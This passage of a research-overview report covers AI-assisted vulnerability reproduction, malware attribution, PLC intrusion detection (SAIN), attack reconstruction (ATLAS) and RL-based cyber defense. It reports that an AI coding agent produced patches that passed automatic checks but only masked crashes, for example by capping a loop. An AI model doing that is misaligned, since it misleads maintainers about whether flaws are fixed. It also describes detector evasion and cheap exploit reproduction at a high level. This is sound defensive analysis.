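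Of the 413 failures, 198 hit the limit of $5 or 45 minutes per attempt. Most of these ran out of money, about 41% while installing the program and about 59% while trying to trigger the flaw. Poor documentation was a common cause. CVE-Genie also couldn't operate graphical interfaces or use demonstrations published as images or video, and its critic agents sometimes rejected valid work.

Ullah and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time and trying 15 flaws again. The system reproduced 8 without the critics and 5 without any feedback between attempts. A single agent doing the whole job reproduced none. But the researchers had chosen these flaws because the full system had already reproduced them in three runs, so no other design could have scored higher. The single agent also received no automated feedback and ran on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.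 The result is good evidence that checking and retrying help, but weak evidence that today's models still need so many separate agents.

### From malware to techniques and campaigns

A defender who finds a weakness learns little about who might exploit it. SEC-3 starts from what attackers leave behind, such as a malicious program on a computer or strange code on a web page.

DeepCapa, a highlight project at the institute's 2025 review, analyzes malicious Windows programs. It identifies what a program can do and matches each ability to a known attacker technique. The usual reference for such techniques is ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the nonprofit MITRE. For example, malware that adds itself to the list of programs Windows opens at startup is using a technique for surviving a restart. An analyst who sees that technique identified knows that rebooting will not remove the malware, and can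 look for the altered setting on other machines.

These labels are more useful for responding to an attack than for identifying the attacker, because many groups use the same techniques. The malware's family, the set of programs that share its code, is a better clue to the attacker's identity. The ACTION AI Institute (2025) also highlighted a Purdue project that introduced a new malware dataset and combined several kinds of classifier to assign programs to families. Even knowing the correct family does not always identify the group, because criminals sell, share and steal each other's tools.

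*From Payload to Plugin*, by Ravindu De Silva and colleagues, studies the attribution of JavaScript injection attacks across the web. In these attacks, attackers add their own code to legitimate websites. The code runs in visitors' browsers, where it might steal card numbers or redirect people to a fraudulent page. The owner of one infected site sees only a local problem. Grouping the injected code from many sites into campaigns can show that hundreds of small incidents are one operation, so that defenders can block the servers behind it or fix a weakness the sites share. The title suggests that this weakness may be a plugin, an add-on that many sites install.

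The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at CCS, a leading security conference, which the ACTION AI Institute announced in November 2026. Identifying a campaign does not by itself reveal who is behind it. Two groups could look like one campaign if they buy the same attack kit, and a single group that changes its code could look like two. These errors are hard to measure because attackers rarely confirm who did what. Still, knowing the campaign may be enough for a defender who only wants to block the attack.

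### What specialized systems still add

General-purpose models can now do much of the work that teams once built specialized systems to do. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the 63 flaws from the DARPA final. Running on a model from early 2025, it correctly patched 33 of them for about $120 in total. It did about as well at patching as Team Atlanta's far larger system, which won the contest and submitted 31 correct patches. The comparison favors Claude Code, however, because it received an input that triggered each flaw and worked on one flaw at a time in a laboratory.

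The specialized systems did better at avoiding bad patches. Claude Code produced patches for 53 flaws that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found that 20 of them, about 38%, were wrong, compared with 16% to 21% of the patches submitted by Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits. Some of Claude Code's wrong patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop. Others changed what the program did. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave the wrong colors along the edges of pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several triggering inputs, fuzz the repaired program or have a model review its own work.

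Stronger models have appeared since. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, for its striking performance in finding and repairing bugs, and they expect better models to allow simpler systems. The parts of these systems that check a model's work are the most likely to remain useful, because a more capable model can also write a more convincing wrong patch. A team that uses a general-purpose agent still has to install the software, recognize duplicate findings and decide when a fix is safe to release.

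Benchmarks can show how fast the models are catching up. CyberGym, which UC Berkeley researchers presented at ACTION's 2025 review, tests AI agents on a large collection of real vulnerabilities. At the 2026 review, the Berkeley group presented ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks (ACTION Institute agenda). Such tests become less reliable as they age, since a model's training data may include an old flaw and its fix. CVE-Genie could help by turning newly published flaws into test cases at low cost.

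### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same tools can help attackers, who need only one flaw that works and can tell whether an attack succeeds by trying it. Defenders need a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and automatic checks still miss many bad patches. Defenders then have to install the patch everywhere.

CVE-Genie's results show why delays in installing fixes matter. Ullah and colleagues removed the security advisories for their 15 test flaws, leaving the public description and the developers' fix, and the system still reproduced 11. Successful runs in their early tests took about 18 minutes and cost about $2. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to reproduce a flaw quickly and cheaply. Ullah and colleagues released only flaws that already had a public patch and argue that the benefit to defenders outweighs the risk. That argument is reasonable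 for software that updates itself, but less so for pump controllers that a utility can restart only during planned maintenance.

Defenders have one advantage in that they can check new code before anyone uses it. The contest systems were particularly good at this. Of the 22 planted flaws they found that ordinary fuzzing had missed, 15 were in tasks that pointed to a recent code change. A project that ran such a system on every proposed change could stop many flaws before release. The systems have also kept finding flaws in existing software. By OpenSSF's count, Team Atlanta has since found 25 in 16 open-source projects, and developers have fixed nine of them and confirmed eight more.

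More discoveries also mean more work for the people who maintain software. Curl's maintainer recalled receiving over 600 possible issues from a single AI tool, some of them mistaken. This makes SEC-1's original question more pressing, because someone has to decide which flaws matter in a particular system. ARTIPHISHELL and CVE-Genie can show that a flaw is real, but neither determines whether the affected program runs on a receptionist's laptop or on the workstation that controls the pumps.

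## Detecting intrusions and responding to them

Some attackers will get in anyway, through a flaw nobody has fixed or an employee they have tricked. SEC-2 (detection) aims to notice them, and SEC-4 (response and recovery) aims to stop them and repair the damage. AI-4 is supposed to provide ways to plan against an opponent who reacts. The fullest public example of this work is a demonstration on GATE, the institute's cyber range.

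### A staged attack on a simulated city

GATE launched in early 2024 and runs on Amazon's cloud service. Yeke, Ozmen and colleagues describe its three main parts in *Globally Accessible Test Environment (GATE) Attacks and Defense Agents*. The smart city consists of Linux machines that the occupants of smart homes use. Las Palomas Power Plant simulates a reactor in which two feeds combine and give off heat. The Great Aqueduct simulates a water treatment plant run by PLCs. Suricata, an open-source, rule-based intrusion-detection program, monitors the network.

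The demonstration begins when a phishing website persuades someone in the city to download and run a malicious program. The attacker uses the program to steal schematics of the industrial equipment, then moves to the power plant's human-machine interface (HMI), the screen from which operators control the plant. From there the attacker changes the PLC's settings until the simulated plant explodes. The attacker then moves to the aqueduct and sends its equipment a malicious command that makes a water tank overflow.

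Yeke and colleagues also showed the attack with two defense agents in place. SAIN, which guards the PLCs, blocked the attack on the plant and notified ATLAS, which reconstructed the attacker's steps.

### How SAIN recognizes a dangerous command

A PLC's program moves through a series of states, such as filling a tank and then draining it. Many older detectors learn one normal range for each variable and apply it in every state. An attacker can stay within those ranges and still do something that is dangerous in the current state.

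Take an invented water tank whose inlet valve normally behaves like this:

| State | Normal opening of the inlet valve |
|---|---|
| Filling | 60–80% |
| Settling | 0% |
| Draining | 0–5% |

A detector with a single range would allow anything from 0 to 80%, so it would accept a command to open the valve to 70%. That command is normal while the tank is filling but would cause an overflow while a full tank is settling. SAIN would compare the command with the limit for the settling state, which is 0%, and refuse it.

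To find such limits, SAIN analyzes the PLC's program to identify its states, the conditions for moving between them and the variables that depend on each other. It then splits a record of normal operation by state and finds each variable's range in each state. A monitor inside the PLC tracks the current state. When an outside request to change a variable arrives, the monitor checks whether the new value is within that state's limits and whether the change would make the program jump to another state too early. If the request fails either check, the monitor refuses it and alerts the operator.

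In *SAIN*, Abbas, Ozmen and colleagues tested the method on a working miniature factory and a simulated chemical plant. They used two days of normal operation to set the limits, eight more to count false alarms and another two for attacks. For comparison, they rebuilt two older detectors. The one by Feng and colleagues learns a single set of ranges, and VetPLC also checks the timing of events.

| Detector | Attacks detected, out of 17 | False positives, factory | False positives, chemical plant |
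|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 5 | 51% | 2% |
| VetPLC | 6 | 25% | 1% |
| SAIN | 17 | 2% | 1% |

The monitor also has to be fast, because a PLC repeats its program many times a second. SAIN lengthened the average cycle from 36 to 37.1 milliseconds in the factory and from 5 to 5.56 in the chemical plant, well within the limits of 150 and 25 milliseconds.

These results are strong evidence that a detector should track what state the equipment is in. They are weaker evidence that SAIN would catch attackers who know its limits, since Abbas and colleagues designed many of the attacks to exploit the older detectors' loose ranges. The evidence is also narrow, because 15 of the 17 attacks were on the same small factory. The method assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the PLC's firmware or physically reach the sensors.

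False positives matter more in SAIN than in a system that only sends alerts, because SAIN rejects the commands it flags. In an emergency, an engineer might need a setting that never appeared in two days of normal operation. A utility would probably want a way to override the rejection, but would have to keep it off the HMI, which the attacker may control.

The basic idea is older than ACTION. *State-aware anomaly detection for industrial control systems* (2018) used detection thresholds that changed with the state of the process. SAIN's main addition is reading the states from the PLC's program. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge funding from ACTION's grant, another NSF grant, the Office of Naval Research and Cisco.

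### How ATLAS reconstructs an attack

SAIN's alert identifies a bad command but not how the attacker became able to send it. ATLAS looks for the earlier steps of the attack in audit logs, the records an operating system keeps of events such as a program opening a file. Alsaheel, Nan and colleagues published *ATLAS* in 2021, two years before the institute began, so ACTION's contribution was to connect the method to the other parts of GATE.

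ATLAS turns the logs into a graph of programs, files and network addresses, linked by actions such as "read" or "connect". An investigation starts from one suspicious item, such as an unfamiliar address. ATLAS pairs it with every other item that might be involved and lists the events around each pair in time order. A neural network trained on earlier attacks then classifies each list as attack or normal activity. The events around all the items that ATLAS associates with the attack form the "attack story".

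In one of the paper's examples, an employee opens an emailed Word document. Word connects to an outside server and downloads a script, which installs a hidden program that sends out PDF files. Another attack might use different file names and a different flaw but follow much the same sequence. ATLAS therefore replaces specific names with general types before it trains the neural network.

Alsaheel and colleagues recreated ten attacks from published reports, four on a single machine and six that spread across several. The logs held about 2.5 million events. On average, ATLAS found 97.29% of the items that belonged to the attack, and 91.06% of the items it flagged were part of the attack. These figures apply when the intruder has not altered the logs.

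Later work casts some doubt on how well that accuracy holds up in other tests. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *AIRTAG*, reported that their system was 2.5 times as fast as ATLAS and produced 16.5% more true positives on average. That gain would be impossible if ATLAS had found 97% of what it was looking for in their tests, so it must have found less, unless they counted its findings differently.

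### What the demonstration established

Yeke and colleagues showed that two separately built programs could work together in one scripted scenario. They do not report error rates for the combination, tests on attacks the agents had not seen before, or trials with security analysts. They describe SAIN stopping the attack on "the chemical plant", presumably their name for the power plant, since it runs on a chemical reaction. They do not say that SAIN stopped the command that overflows the water tank.

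Even where the defense worked, it came late, because SAIN acts when the attacker tries to change the PLC. By then the attacker has stolen the schematics and taken over an operator's screen. Refusing the command leaves the intruder in the network, so someone still has to isolate and restore the infected machines. ATLAS's account could help identify them. Yeke and colleagues do not describe that recovery work, although it is half of SEC-4's task.

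Detecting the intruder earlier would depend on tools such as Suricata. *Enhancing Network Security and Intelligent Agent Development in a Cyber Range*, by Munn, Feng and colleagues, describes a student project that built a pipeline for adding new rules to GATE. The students wrote a script to trigger the rules for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic. They list false positives, alert fatigue and complexity as challenges, so the overload that ACTION wants to relieve appeared even in a small simulated city.

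The students also worked on an agent that reads each log entry together with the entries around it, so it can connect a suspicious login with password guesses and access to data. Munn and colleagues do not say how often the agent was right.

*GATE*, a later poster by Yeke, Yu and colleagues that uses the same attack, lists further agents to add: one to correlate events, one to share information, and one to interact with people. The demonstration therefore still lacked the human-agent teaming at the center of ACTION's plan.

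According to the ACTION AI Institute, Matthew Lau of Georgia Tech presented a project at its 2025 review to launch GATE on SPHERE, an NSF-funded facility for security experiments. A shared facility could let outside researchers repeat the demonstration and test GATE against their own attacks, which would be a much harder test. The institute scheduled 45 minutes for another GATE demonstration at its June 2026 review, but the agenda does not list the agents involved or any results.

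### Detectors that fail under evasion or in new networks

SEC-2 is also supposed to make detectors hard to evade. One attack from the SAIN tests shows how an intruder can easily get past a detector with loose limits. A robot arm in the miniature factory carries a workpiece to a storage rack, and the attacker keeps changing the arm's vertical speed until the workpiece swings and falls. The detector by Feng and colleagues misses the attack because every speed stays between 500 and 800, the range the arm uses during the process. The attacker also mixes fast and slow movements so that the journey still takes the usual ten seconds, which defeats VetPLC's timing check.

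Attackers can evade network detectors by working slowly. If a rule raises an alert at ten failed logins an hour, an intruder can make nine guesses an hour, or 216 a day, without triggering it. Lowering the threshold would flag more intruders but also more employees who have forgotten their passwords. Cheng-yun Yang of Purdue presented a study of this "low and slow" evasion to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the ACTION AI Institute.

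A detector can also fail without any effort from the attacker. According to the ACTION AI Institute, threat-detection models frequently fail on a different network or in a later period, and this problem prompted the 2026 Georgia Tech student project that João Hespanha collaborated on. A detector trained on one utility's traffic may flag another utility's normal maintenance as an attack.

A language model does not necessarily solve this problem. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* describes an outside test on data from a water treatment plant. To monitor the whole process, a detector built on a language model needed more memory than the 96 gigabytes its machine had. When the researchers limited it to parts of the plant, it raised alerts almost constantly. A newer model might do better, but SAIN's approach has the advantage that an engineer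 can read the limit a command has broken.

### Choosing a response

After a detector raises an alert, someone has to choose whether to wait, investigate or disconnect a machine. Leto, a 2026 highlight project by Pirouz Naghavi of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses reinforcement learning to make such choices. The Department of Homeland Security invited Naghavi to present research at one of its monthly meetings. Public descriptions of Leto omit its actions, reward and results, but other researchers have described the general method in detail.

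*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), which is outside work, treats defense as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. The "state" is the true condition of the network, including which machines the attacker controls and how far the attack has progressed. The defender cannot see the state and has only noisy evidence from detectors. After each action, the network moves to a new state and the defender receives a reward, which might be negative if a machine is compromised or out of service. The agent learns to choose actions that make this total as large as possible on average:

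r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

An invented example shows why the evidence needs careful handling. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an intruder controls a certain workstation. A detector raises an alert for 80% of compromised machines and 5% of clean ones. After an alert, the chance that the workstation is compromised is:

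(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

Suppose the agent loses 5 points for the work lost when it isolates the workstation and 20 points for leaving an intruder on it. Waiting then has an expected loss of 12.8 points, so the agent should isolate the workstation. But if the chance of an intrusion was 1% before the alert, it rises to only 14% afterward. The expected loss from waiting is then 2.8 points, so the agent should not isolate the workstation.

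This calculation covers only one step. Reinforcement learning is useful when a choice also affects what happens later. For example, waiting ten minutes might produce better evidence but give the intruder time to reach the pumps. An agent learns these trade-offs through many attempts, most of which would be unacceptable on a working utility, so it has to practise in a simulation. What it learns depends on how realistic the simulated attacker is and whether the rewards reflect real consequences. If the penalty for shutting down machines is too small, for instance, the agent will shut them down unnecessarily.

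A fixed simulated attacker is also unrealistic, because real attackers change their behavior when a defense works. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, trained an attacker and a defender against each other, so that each adapted to the other's improvements. They made the problem manageable by modelling it as a stopping game, in which the main decision is when to act, though a real response team also has to decide what to do.

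### Planning against an opponent

A small game shows the kind of guarantee that AI-4 hopes to get from game theory. Suppose a water utility has one analyst, who can closely watch either the pumps or the billing system each night. The table shows the utility's loss in an invented game, where a closely watched system suffers no damage:

| | Attacker targets the pumps | Attacker targets billing |
|---|---|---|
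| Analyst watches the pumps | 0 | 4 |
| Analyst watches billing | 12 | 0 |

If the analyst watches the pumps every night because they are worth more, an attacker who notices will target billing, and the utility will lose 4 each time. The analyst can do better by choosing at random. If *p* is the chance of watching the pumps, the average loss is 12(1 − *p*) when the attacker targets the pumps and 4*p* when the attacker targets billing. Both equal 3 at *p* = 0.75. Even an attacker who knows this probability cannot push the average loss above 3, as long as each night's choice stays secret.

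The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the table. If a billing breach actually causes a loss of 8, an attacker who targets billing every night will cause an average loss of 6. The utility could reduce that to 4.8 by watching the pumps on 60% of nights, but only if it knew the true loss from a breach. Real networks also allow thousands of possible moves, and defenders often don't know what an attacker wants.

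Hespanha's group studies a related problem, in which the best choice can change over time. Sean Anderson, a doctoral student in the group, presented *Learning with Contextual Information in Non-Stationary Environments* as a highlight project in 2025. In such problems, the "context" is what the defender knows before acting, such as the type of alert and the time of day. The environment is "non-stationary" if the right action for a given context can change.

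For example, suppose that 100 night-time logins from a contractor were harmless, but the next ten were malicious because an intruder had stolen the password. An agent that weighs all its experience equally would estimate the risk of the next login at 9%, while one that uses only the last 20 cases would estimate it at 50%. Forgetting faster helps the agent notice a change, but also makes it overreact to a few unusual cases. The institute's agenda includes no results for Anderson's project, so it is hard to judge how much progress the group has made on this trade-off.

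### Testing agents beside commercial security software

For the 2026 review, ACTION invited Kerri Prinos of Horizon3.ai, an outside security company, to speak about autonomous defense. One paper linked to the talk, *Stable Agentic Control* (2026), comes close to what AI-4 is trying to do. A language model chooses security settings from a fixed list, while conventional programs calculate the attacker's best reply. This design cut the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simple rule-based strategy, with the same result in all 40 runs. The paper also gives a computer-checked proof that the system stays stable, but the proof covers only attackers who choose from a fixed list of moves.

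In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) then tested agents of a similar design in a more realistic setting. They built a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender, a widely used commercial product. In each round, an agent chose security settings, Horizon3.ai's automated attack tool tried to break in, and the agent used the results to choose its next settings. One agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other on a smaller security model from Cisco.

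Microsoft Defender also acts on its own, which made the agents' contribution hard to measure. The settings chosen by the Claude agent accounted for only 1.8% of the blocked actions in the logs, and those chosen by the Cisco agent for 0.7%. Nearly all the rest came from Microsoft's automatic system. That system also changed during the study. With no agent and the same settings, it blocked 111 actions in one test and 991 in another two days later. A researcher who had installed an agent between those tests could easily have credited it with the increase.

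The logs were misleading too. Microsoft reports some repeated blocks only once an hour per program, so the agents' true share may have been higher. A rule against password theft fired 55 times, but mostly because of ordinary Windows activity. The study covered only one small network and one attack tool, which the researchers' company sells. Even so, it shows why a large gain in a game-theoretic model may be hard to find in a working network.

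Prinos and Brush recommend measuring each defense separately and checking its logs against the attacker's own record of what succeeded. ACTION could do this on GATE by repeating the nine-step attack with no defenses, then with SAIN alone, and then with other agents added one at a time. It would also need to run normal operations without an attack to count how often the agents interrupt legitimate work.
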